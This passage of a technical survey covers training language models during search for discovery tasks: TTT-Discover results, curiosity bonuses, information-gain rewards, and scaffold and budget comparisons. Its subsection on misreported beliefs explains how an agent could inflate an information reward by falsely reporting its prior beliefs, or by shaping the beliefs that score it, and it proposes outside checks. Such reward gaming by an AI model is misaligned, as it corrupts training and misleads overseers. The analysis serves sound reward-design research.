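The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human result, the best earlier AI result and the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model.

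| Task | Best human | Earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower is better* | | | | |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| TriMul kernel, A100 (µs) | 4,532 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul kernel, H100 (µs) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| *Higher is better* | | | | |
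| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| AtCoder contest 39 | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (millions) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Denoising, blood cells | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Denoising, lung cells | 0.64 | – | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The Erdős problem asks how evenly one can spread the differences between two equal halves of the numbers from 1 to $2n$. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound by about one part in 8,000. That is 16 times the improvement made by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search with frozen models. However, independent attempts by the untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve's bound, by more than a third as much as TTT-Discover did. On circle packing, another problem from the AlphaEvolve work, TTT-Discover only matched the best known results.

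TriMul is an operation in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. TTT-Discover's best TriMul kernel took less than half as long as the best human entry on an A100 GPU. The organizers of the kernel competition said it used a similar strategy to the best human entry but executed it better. They warned that its use of 16-bit numbers, which the rules allowed, might cause instability in full workloads. On a second kernel task, from DeepSeek's inference software, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

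The AtCoder tasks are past contests in which entrants write programs for hard optimization problems. TTT-Discover would have won both. In contest 39, it started from an earlier AI program that would have placed fifth, and it would have won by 65 points out of 567,000.

The biology task is to remove measurement noise from counts of gene activity in single cells. TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the two datasets. An evolutionary search with the same model and number of attempts did nearly as well, scoring 0.70 and 0.71, even though its prompts grew so long that many attempts reached the context limit. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the algorithm, cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

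### Weight updates and reuse of earlier solutions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on TriMul with parts removed or replaced, keeping the number of attempts the same. These times come from their own H100 tests, so they differ slightly from the official ones above.

| Weight updates | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best kernel (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | yes | 1,203 |
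| Entropic, $\beta = 2$ | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| None | yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| None | no | 5,352 |

Reuse alone cut the running time by 61%, while training alone cut it by about 1%. When the policy could build on earlier solutions, training with the entropic objective cut the time by another 42%. Without that training, the search would not have beaten the best human kernel, which ran in 1,371 µs. Training on the average reward added almost nothing to reuse, which fits Si and colleagues' experiments, where the proposer failed to find better ideas. But this is one task, with one result for each version, and a lucky early kernel can change the outcome of a run.

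*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) also reports poor results from ordinary GRPO on kernel tasks. Performance peaked after one or two steps and then fell. That experiment used only 320 attempts and did not reuse earlier solutions, so it is weak evidence about runs as long as TTT-Discover's.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether the weights need to change at all. They kept TTT-Discover's archive and selection rule but froze the model and added a written memory. One part of the memory holds practical lessons about getting code to run, and the other holds ideas that had raised the score. The frozen model writes the memory and reads it in later prompts. The table gives their results with gpt-oss-120b.

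| Version | Erdős (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no memory | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.953682 |
| Trained | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Frozen, with memory | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.960784 |

Training beat the frozen model without memory on all three problems, but the frozen model with memory did slightly better than training. With Qwen3-8B, the frozen model with memory also used 83% to 85% less computation than training. But Liu, Chen and colleagues copied the training scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the training, and the differences between the two methods are small enough that another run might reverse them.

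*HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to write the program that directs a second, frozen model. Here, however, updating the first model's weights gave better results sooner than updating the context, with the same number of attempts. It is therefore unsettled whether a written memory can generally replace training.

Training a smaller model is another way to save computation. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, use the entropic objective to train an eight-billion-parameter model that proposes changes, while a larger frozen model writes the code. Si and colleagues' system divides the work the same way. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, with gpt-oss-120b writing the code, the two models scored 83.19 and cost about 58% less than training gpt-oss-120b itself, which scored 83.72. When GLM-5.2 wrote the code instead, the score rose to 91.89, above the best human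 result of 89.10.

### CURIO's bonus for surprising text

The entropic objective may abandon a promising approach because its first versions score badly. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, add a bonus for exploration. They train a small network alongside the policy to predict the policy's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just written. The prediction error is

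$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \phi(h_{t+1}) - f(\phi(h_t), y_t) \right\rVert$$

where $h_t$ is the policy's internal state before token $y_t$, $\phi$ encodes the state and $f$ makes the prediction. CURIO rescales the errors across each round of training and sets the bonus to zero wherever the policy wrote its most probable token. It then adds the bonus $b_t$ to the ordinary advantage:

$$\tilde{A}_t = A_t + \eta\, b_t$$

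The weight $\eta$ starts at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the task, and falls to a tenth of that during training. An unusual token gets a positive bonus if the internal state that follows it is unexpected, and a negative bonus if that state is predictable. Unlike a reward for information gain, the bonus does not depend on what the experiment reveals.

Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with their own version of TTT-Discover, which is the CURIO program with $\eta$ set to zero. The table gives averages over three runs.

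| Task | 8B model | 14B model | 235B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380995 → 0.380932 | 0.380979 → 0.380919 | 0.380918 → 0.380880 |
| Largest determinant (higher is better) | 0.581 → 0.605 | 0.586 → 0.606 | 0.785 → 0.928 |
| Denoising, blood cells (higher is better) | 0.684 → 0.701 | 0.690 → 0.705 | 0.701 → 0.716 |
| Denoising, lung cells (higher is better) | 0.647 → 0.717 | 0.701 → 0.722 | 0.725 → 0.741 |

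The determinant task is to fill a 29 × 29 grid with 1s and −1s so that the determinant is as large as possible. The 235B model improved by 18% on this task. CURIO also did better on all three autocorrelation problems and tied on circle packing.

The consistency across tasks and model sizes is encouraging, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. They also chose the starting value of $\eta$ for most tasks by trying several values on those same tasks, which favors CURIO. On the Erdős problem, CURIO's average with the 8B model equals the 0.380932 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported for TTT-Discover with a model of the same size, so the gain there is no larger than the difference between two sets of TTT-Discover results.

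It is also unclear whether curiosity led to new ideas. CURIO's programs differed more from one another, but the measure compares only their length, number of lines and characters. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither this measure nor the prediction error shows that the ideas are new. The encoder could also learn to give every state the same code, which would make the prediction error zero and remove the signal.

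### What the trained weights can do elsewhere

A record on one problem is little evidence of general judgment, because training fits the weights to that problem. After thousands of scored attempts on the Erdős problem, a policy may have learned which changes lower the bound there without learning how to choose experiments for a new problem.

The policy seems to learn more than how to avoid errors. On the first autocorrelation inequality, its early solutions used gradient-based optimization. It then moved to linear programming, following ideas from an existing paper, and later concentrated the calculation on the constraints closest to their limits. These changes of method are useful, but they are weak evidence of judgment because the policy settled on them only after many scored attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that, with Qwen3-8B, training raised the average share of valid programs.

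Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not aim for a model that generalizes, and they report transfer only for the solutions it finds. The policy trained only on H100 timings, but its TriMul kernels also beat the best human entries on three other GPUs. This is good evidence that the kernels are fast, but it does not show whether the trained weights would help with a different operation.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025), an earlier method that also trains on one problem during the search, does test its trained weights on other tasks. After a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on circle packing, its average performance on those tasks rose significantly, often matching or beating runs that had trained on them directly, but its best results improved only slightly. The abstract describes this as learning "evolving capabilities" that help on unseen tasks. But all the tasks use the same scaffold, so familiarity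 with it could explain much of the higher average, as with ML-Agent.

Training on many problems is a more direct way to seek general ability. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models on 371 optimization tasks and reports an average gain of 10.22% on 22 held-out tasks. These models can then be trained further on a single problem. On the Erdős problem, a model that was first trained on many tasks did better than the same model without that earlier training.

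## Rewarding experiments for what they reveal

The rewards described so far rise when an experiment produces a better result, such as a more accurate classifier, a faster kernel or a tighter bound. But researchers also run experiments to find out which of several explanations is right, and they can learn as much from a failure as from a success. An information reward gives an agent credit for reducing uncertainty, whether or not the result is favorable.

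The usual measure is expected information gain (EIG), which Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trace to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Let $\theta$ be the unknown explanation, $x$ an experiment and $y$ its result. Then

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, x)]\big], \qquad H[p] = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

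The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain explanation has 0 bits. EIG is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it.

Suppose a new training recipe scores worse than the old one. It has four changes, two to the data and two to the code, and exactly one of them caused the drop, with each equally likely. The table compares four experiments, where "success" means reaching the old recipe's score.

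| Experiment | Chance of success | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old recipe again | 0.95 | 0 |
| Combine the new data with the old code | 0.50 | 1 |
| The same, but 10% of results are misleading | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Undo one of the four changes | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The old recipe succeeds with probability 0.95 whichever change is at fault, so running it doesn't help identify the fault. A run that combines the new data with the old code succeeds if the fault is in the code and fails if it is in the data. Either result rules out two of the four explanations. An agent rewarded for success chooses the old recipe, while one rewarded for information chooses the combination.

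An agent trained on the information reward still needs to write working code. If the script for the second experiment has a 40% chance of crashing regardless of which explanation is true, the experiment yields only 0.6 bits on average.

### Learning to ask informative questions

Choosing experiments by their EIG is called Bayesian experimental design. The calculation is slow because the agent must compare many possible experiments and results at every step. Amortized experimental design moves the calculation to training, where EIG is the reward, so the trained model can propose a good experiment directly.

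Hartmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters in this way on Twenty Questions, a game in which the player identifies a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions. Each question is an experiment, and its result is the answer a larger frozen model gives.

The hypothesis set comes from the model in training. It lists possible targets, and the method drops those that conflict with earlier answers. The same model then estimates the probability $p_n$ that each remaining target would give the answer "yes". For a sample of $N$ targets (15 in these experiments), the estimate is

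$$\text{EIG} \approx h\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(p_n)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ of "yes". A question scores well if the targets disagree about the answer but each target's own answer is clear.

The full reward adds this estimate for one question to an outcome reward that covers that question and the next two. A correct guess scores 5 and any other question scores −1, with each later question discounted by a further factor of 0.9. After rescaling, the outcome part ranges from −1, if all three questions miss, to 1.85 for an immediate correct guess. The information part ranges from 0 to 1, so a correct guess counts for more than even the most informative question. But early in a game every attempt usually misses, and the information part then determines which question GRPO reinforces.

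The models rarely guessed a specific target at first, so Hartmann and colleagues used only the outcome reward for the first 20 of 40 training epochs. They then tested the models on animals and plants, two categories outside the training data. BED-LLM, the comparison method, leaves the weights unchanged and estimates EIG for several candidate questions at every turn. The table gives the percentage of games solved within 20 questions.

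| Model and category | Untrained | Trained | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long per game as the trained models. However, the gains for the 14B model are small, and it is unclear how much the information reward contributed at either size. The trained 7B model also began guessing specific targets earlier in the game, which the outcome reward encourages directly. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the two rewards to future work.

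They also tested the trained models on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice medical question. Little of the improvement carried over. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7B model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the 14B model.

### A fixed hypothesis set and expected rewards

A model that lists its own hypotheses can miss the right one or misjudge how likely each answer is. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a fixed list of 200 equally likely animals and has GPT-5, rather than the policy, estimate the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal and question. The policy, a small Gemma 4 model, writes its reasoning and then a question. It is trained with GRPO and rewarded only for gaining information, not for identifying the target.

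The fixed list allows two versions of the reward. The realized gain depends on the game's actual target $\theta^*$ and answer $y$:

$$r_{\text{real}} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta^*, x)}{p(y \mid h, x)}$$

Here $h$ is the history of earlier questions and answers. The expected gain is the average of this quantity over every animal and answer, weighted by their current probabilities, and it exactly equals the EIG for the list.

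In the recipe example, undoing one change has a realized gain of 2 bits if that change was the fault and 0.42 bits if it was not. A reward based on realized gain is therefore almost five times as large for the same decision when the agent is lucky. The expected gain is 0.81 bits in both cases.

Averaging also removes a bias. Only 100 of the 200 animals appeared as targets in training. Suppose the answer to a first question is "yes" for half of those 100 and "no" for all the others. Then "yes" is correct for 50 of the 200 animals, a probability of 0.25, but it occurs in half of the training games. The realized gain averages 1.21 bits, more than the 1 bit that a yes-or-no answer can reveal on average, because it also rewards the mismatch between the list and the training targets. The expected gain, which uses the probabilities from the full list, is 0.81 bits.

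The policy trained on expected gain solved 43.3% of animal games, compared with 34.0% for the one trained on realized gain. It also did better on plants and countries but worse on celebrities, where it solved 17.3% compared with 23.3%. Kriz and colleagues caution that the comparison does not prove that less noise caused the improvement.

### Credit for experiments that prepare later ones

Some experiments reveal nothing about the main question but make the next experiment more useful. Measuring how much scores vary between random seeds, for instance, does not tell a researcher which of two methods is better, but it does tell them how many runs they need to find out. A reward for immediate information gives such an experiment nothing. Kriz and colleagues therefore also tested a reward that includes the gains from later steps:

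$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

With $K = 1$, only the current experiment counts. With $K = 2$, the next one also counts, discounted by $\gamma$.

They tested this on a puzzle with 32 possible diseases and 24 diagnostic tests in three groups of eight. Only one group works in any given game, and a 25th test reveals which one but gives no information about the disease. The policy trained with $K = 1$ preferred a diagnostic test that might give information immediately, while the one trained with $K = 2$ learned to start with the 25th test. The $K = 2$ policy identified slightly fewer diseases than the $K = 1$ policy after one test (3.1% against 5.2%) but far more after five (75.0% against 30.2%). Each figure comes from a single training run of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

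Looking ahead helped much less in Twenty Questions, where the $K = 2$ policy gained only about 0.02 bits more per question than the $K = 1$ policy over three questions. Nearly every question in that game can be informative by itself, so there is less need for preparatory questions. Research that first needs new measuring tools may be more like the disease puzzle.

### Results on unseen hypotheses

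The animals in Kriz and colleagues' test games were never training targets, but they were on the list of 200 that defined the reward. Games about plants, celebrities and countries therefore better test whether the policy learned to ask good questions in general. The trained policy solved more games than the untrained model in all three categories. A copy trained to ask questions without reasoning first did worse than the untrained model on plants, which suggests that training the reasoning helped the skill transfer to other categories. These results come from repeated tests of one trained model per method.

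For a test on MediQ, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate policy on games about diseases in three medical specialties. GPT-5 made the final diagnosis for both the trained and untrained policies, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the questions they asked. On 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%, and on 92 cases from other specialties it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains are four and five more correct cases, so luck could account for much of them. But the test separates the choice of questions from the use of the answers, which few of the machine learning experiments do.

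### Paying for a correct conclusion

Rewards can also treat positive and negative findings equally without measuring information. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to test hypotheses on existing scientific datasets. A hidden graph lists the analyses each task requires and their order. If a task needs five analyses and a final report, each completed step earns a reward of one sixth, whether the evidence supports or contradicts the hypothesis. This gives more detailed credit than a single final reward, but it rewards the agent for following a known plan rather than for finding a more informative one.

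*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) rewards only the agent's conclusion. In its simulated laboratories, the agent receives a claim about a treatment, the data behind it, a log of quality problems and a budget for new experiments. It has seven tool calls to analyze the data, make a first decision, and plan, run and analyze a replication. It must then retain, revise or reject the claim, or declare the evidence insufficient.

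The reward is 1 if a program accepts the whole attempt and 0 otherwise. The program checks that the decisions follow the laboratory's stated rule, that the analyses treat the right units as independent (e.g. cages rather than mice if whole cages received the treatment), that the replication fits the budget, and that every number has a source. A well-supported rejection earns the same reward as a confirmation.

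Lorup trained a nine-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.5 for 16 updates. Each update used 24 new worlds with eight attempts at each. On 30 held-out worlds, its success rate rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a commercial model, reached 44.6% with the same tools and token limits. On a broader set of laboratory analyses with a larger token limit, Flash scored 84.9% and the trained model scored 60.5%.

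The result comes from one training run, so we don't know how much it depends on the random seed. A related run that mixed two kinds of world gives some idea of how unstable training can be, since its success on replication fell from 64.6% to 58.3% between the 12th and 16th updates.

The gain also did not carry over to a second kind of world, in which the agent decides whether two measuring methods are interchangeable. Success there was 14.1% before training and 12.5% after training only on replications. The mixed run, in which a third of the worlds posed this task, raised it to 32.8%. The replication policy therefore seems to have learned a procedure for checking one kind of claim, and probably not a general skill in designing experiments.

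A tight budget can make a reward for correct conclusions favor informative experiments. In one of Lorup's other tasks, the agent must find one contaminated sample among 32 using five tests, each of which shows whether a chosen set of samples contains it. Identifying the sample takes 5 bits of information and each test yields at most 1, so the agent can be sure of succeeding only if every test splits the remaining candidates in half. Lorup fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at many such tasks. Success on this one rose from 32.6% to 80.4%, but most of the gain came from fixing the model's action format. The original model had ended 59% of its attempts without a valid action.

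The same training had the opposite effect on a task about cause and effect. On one type of question, the share of attempts that answered from existing observations without running an intervention rose from 5 of 23 to 19 of 24. Estimates made this way were occasionally close enough to count as correct, so training on successful attempts reinforced the approach. Lorup recommends also checking whether an attempt included the necessary experiment.

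### When the hypotheses or probabilities are wrong

EIG depends on a list of hypotheses and a model of what each one predicts. If the right explanation is missing from the list, the agent can learn to ask the wrong questions. Kriz and colleagues showed this by training a policy on a list of 100 mammals and testing it on all kinds of animals. "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward during training, because the answer was always "yes". The mammal-trained policy solved 16.7% of the games, compared with 41.3% for a policy trained on 100 varied animals, and did worse even when the target was a mammal.

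A longer and more varied list reduces the problem. Increasing it from 100 to 200 animals raised the share of plant games solved from 28.0% to 40.7%. But animals are easier to list than the possible reasons a neural network trains badly.

Another reply is to add hypotheses when the evidence calls for them. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026) does this with frozen language models. The system assigns probabilities to a set of scientific principles. When it finds results far from what the leading principle predicts, a model proposes a new principle, and the system recalculates all the probabilities from the full history. This helps after a surprising result, but until then the EIG still depends on the old set, so it can undervalue the experiment that would show a principle is missing.

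The predicted probabilities are another weak point. GPT-5 can easily judge whether an otter has fur, but judging how a code change will affect a training run under each possible explanation is much harder. Qwen3.5-9B scored near chance in Lee and colleagues' comparisons of programs, which suggests that small prompted models would predict such effects poorly.

Such errors can greatly inflate the reward. Suppose the model assigns an experiment a 0.95 probability of success under two of the four explanations and 0.05 under the other two. By that estimate, the experiment yields 0.71 bits. If the true probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, it yields only 0.03 bits. Running some experiments and comparing the results with the predictions would expose this overconfidence, much as Yang, Sarwar and colleagues' method corrected predicted scores with real ones.

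### Information that changes no decision

An experiment can yield a full bit without being useful. Decision theory measures usefulness by the value of information, which is how much the result is expected to improve the best available action $a$:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

where $u$ is the benefit of the action. Suppose the team with the faulty recipe can restore either the old data or the old code, and gains 1 if this removes the fault. Without the experiment, it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. With it, it always does, so the experiment is worth 0.5. Now suppose the team can also restore everything for a sure gain of 0.9. The experiment still yields 1 bit but is worth only 0.1.

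One response is to define the hypotheses by the decision to be made, for example "restore the data" and "restore the code", so that irrelevant details earn no reward. Another is to add a reward for the final outcome, as Hartmann and colleagues do. They argue that asking informative questions and knowing when to act are different skills. Lorup's reward avoids the problem by scoring only the decision, but it gives no separate credit to the experiments that led to it.

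Pu and colleagues weigh information against its cost. Their system chooses the experiment with the lowest ratio

$$\frac{\Delta(x)^2}{I(x)}$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the experiment's expected result falls short of the best achievable one, and $I$ is its expected information about the principles. An experiment with a shortfall of 0.1 and 0.1 bits has a ratio of 0.10. One with a shortfall of 0.2 and 1 bit has a ratio of 0.04, so the system accepts the worse expected result in order to learn more. Neither EIG nor this ratio includes computing time, though a researcher could divide the information by the GPU-hours it takes.

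### Misreported beliefs

If the reward depends on beliefs the agent reports, the agent can increase its reward by misreporting them. Suppose the reward is the increase in the log probability the agent gives to the correct answer. An agent that honestly reports moving from 0.5 to 0.9 receives 0.85 bits. If it claims to have started at 0.1, it receives 3.17 bits for the same experiment.

Hartmann and colleagues' method carries a milder version of this risk. The policy's questions earn the reward, but the same changing model supplies the hypotheses and probabilities used to calculate it. Kriz and colleagues write the gradient for such a method as

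$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\phi(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights, $\tau$ for a series of questions and answers, and $R_\phi$ for the information reward. The first term improves the questions. The second changes the beliefs that determine the reward, so an update that followed it could raise the reward without better questions.

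A fixed outside model removes the second term, since changing the policy no longer changes how the reward scores a given question. But the policy can still learn to generate questions that GPT-5 misjudges. Scoring the agent's predictions against real results is another safeguard, because it penalizes false confidence. If the reward is based on a change in belief, the starting probability must also come from outside the agent.

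### The gap to machine learning research

None of these five projects applies an information reward to machine learning experiments. Hartmann et al. and Kriz et al. tested their trained models on guessing games and simulated medical interviews. Lorup used simulated laboratories, Xu et al. used existing datasets, and Pu et al. used computer models of materials and molecules. CURIO gives a bonus for surprising text, which is not an information reward.

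In a first test, researchers could plant a different fault in each of 16 copies of a small training script and give the agent one copy without revealing its fault. Running a diagnostic experiment on all 16 copies would measure the probabilities that a language model would otherwise have to guess. With five random seeds per copy, each new diagnostic would need 80 runs. At 14 seconds per run, the average for Zhou and colleagues' miniature tasks, this would take about 19 minutes of machine time, compared with 14 seconds for a reward based on a single result. Researchers could then test the trained policy on faults outside the original 16 and compare it with a policy trained only to repair the score.

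## Separating the trained model from its scaffold and its search budget

Several projects described so far report that a small trained model beat a larger frozen one. But the two agents usually differ in more than training. They may run in different scaffolds, make different numbers of attempts, or have different information when they choose a final answer, and any of these differences can change which agent wins.

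Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) show in *MARS* how much the scaffold alone can matter. They ran two Google models in three scaffolds on all 75 MLE-bench competitions, with the same hardware and 24 hours per competition. Their own scaffold, also called MARS, splits the code into modules, records lessons from earlier attempts and favors solutions that run quickly. The table gives the share of attempts that won a medal.

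| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |

Switching to the newer model adds 9 to 13 points, while switching the scaffold from AIDE to MARS adds 20 to 24. The older model in MARS beats the newer one in AIDE by more than 10 points. If someone had fine-tuned the older model before running it in MARS and published only that comparison, readers would probably have credited the fine-tuning for the lead.

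### The comparison that would settle it

Let $Y(w,s,b)$ be an agent's average score with weights $w$ (0 for untrained, 1 for trained) in scaffold $s$ with search budget $b$. The effect of training in that scaffold and at that budget is

$$\Delta(s,b) = Y(1,s,b) - Y(0,s,b)$$

A full comparison would measure $\Delta$ at several budgets and in several scaffolds, including some not used in training. The rule for choosing the final answer would stay the same throughout. If $\Delta$ were similar in all these settings, the gain would come from the weights. If it were large only in the training scaffold, the policy would mostly have learned to use that scaffold. If it shrank toward zero as the budget grew, training would mainly have reduced the amount of search needed.

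This comparison still treats training as free. Training can involve thousands of experiments, and an untrained model could have spent the same resources on more search. If training costs $C$ and researchers use the policy on $N$ tasks, a fairer measure is

$$Y(1,s,b) - Y\!\left(0,s,b + \tfrac{C}{N}\right)$$

Yang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each competition, so $N$ is 1 and $C$ is at least 192 GPU-hours, enough for eight 24-hour runs on one GPU. In MLE-bench, allowing eight attempts instead of one doubled o1-preview's medal rate. By contrast, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues spent 349 GPU-hours on one nine-billion-parameter policy and tested it on 74 competitions, or less than five GPU-hours per competition.

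Experience stored in a scaffold needs the same accounting. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) collects reusable skills from its earlier work. It won medals in 40.9% of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions in a single pass from a cold start, and in 77.3% over a longer campaign while accumulating skills. The 12-hour limit on each run does not include the time spent on the earlier runs that produced those skills.

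### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

Suppose policy A scores 0.60 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, and policy B scores 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best of $n$ independent attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

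| Attempts | $m_n$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Policy B is better when only one attempt can be run, and policy A is better when 128 can. Training on the average reward can turn a policy like A into one like B, because it raises the average while narrowing the range of proposals. This may have happened to Si and colleagues' idea generator, whose average reward rose while its best ideas did not improve.

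The table assumes that the agent can tell which attempt is best. Suppose it has to choose by a validation score with its own random error, which has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 128 attempts, the chosen solution then scores about 0.78 on average for policy A and 0.71 for policy B, and the two policies tie at nine or ten attempts instead of six. Choosing by the test score avoids this loss, which is one reason Yang and colleagues' best-of-128 scores are hard to compare with AIDE's.

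Yue and colleagues found a similar reversal in mathematics and programming (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, 2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

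For example, suppose an untrained model has a 0.05 probability of solving any problem on each attempt. It solves 5% of problems in one attempt and 99.9% within 128. After training, it solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.90 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt rate rises to 54%, but its rate over 128 attempts falls to 60%.

There have been two main replies. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues argued that an untrained model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, so pass@k overstates what it can do. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

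The objection about faulty reasoning is weaker for machine learning experiments, because a fast and correct kernel is useful however the model arrived at it. The evidence from kernels also favors training more than Yue and colleagues' results do. Baronio and colleagues trained a model and raised the share of tasks it solved within 16 attempts from 56% to 82%. But a reversal may appear only with more attempts, and they did not report the comparison with hundreds.

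### Scaffolds with the model held fixed

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) isolated one part of the scaffold, the strategy for choosing the next experiment. They ran six strategies three times on each of 18 research tasks, with 100 experiments per run. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor and experiment runner. The score is the improvement on held-out test data as a share of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.10.

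The strategies' average scores ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. The tree search from The AI Scientist v2, an automated research system, scored highest. Autoresearch, which keeps a change if it improves the validation score and otherwise undoes it, averaged 0.192. One privacy task accounts for about 40% of the gap between the best and worst strategies, since three strategies scored around 0.5 on it and the other three scored close to zero. Without that task, the averages range from 0.139 to 0.176.

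Zou and colleagues then built a strategy that starts like Autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, but they designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks. They also found almost no correlation between a run's final score and the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried. Runs that moved further from the starting code did slightly better. If the same holds for trained policies, preventing diversity collapse will help only when the added variety includes larger changes to the starting code.

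The differences are much larger when the tools and memory also vary. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5, an open-weight model, in three scaffolds on MLE-bench Lite. It won medals in 34.9% of attempts in AIDE, 65.2% in ML-Master 2.0 and 81.8% in AiScientist, the team's own system. AiScientist's specialized agents pass plans, logs and results to one another through shared files. Removing these files lowered the medal rate by 31.8 points but hardly changed the share of valid submissions. The files therefore seem to have helped more with later improvements than with getting a first script to run.

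A better scaffold can also make up for a smaller search budget. MARS won medals in 28.4% of attempts with four hours per competition and $9.60 per attempt, while AIRA won medals in 24.4% with 24 hours and $39.00.

A scaffold's advantage can change with the budget, too. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared their scaffold with a simple coding loop that used the same Gemini models. Pro² Agent first researches what is likely to make a task difficult, then designs a solution. On MLE-bench Lite, its first complete solution earned a medal 57.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the simple loop. After five solutions, the figures were 66.7% and 30.3%, which narrowed the gap from 45.5 points to 36.4.

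### Trained and untrained weights in two scaffolds

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) come close to the full comparison in *MLExpert*. They started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, about three billion of them active at a time. They fine-tuned it on general coding and tool-use attempts, then on stronger models' attempts at machine learning and scientific tasks. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on Kaggle-style tasks, excluding any that overlap with MLE-bench.

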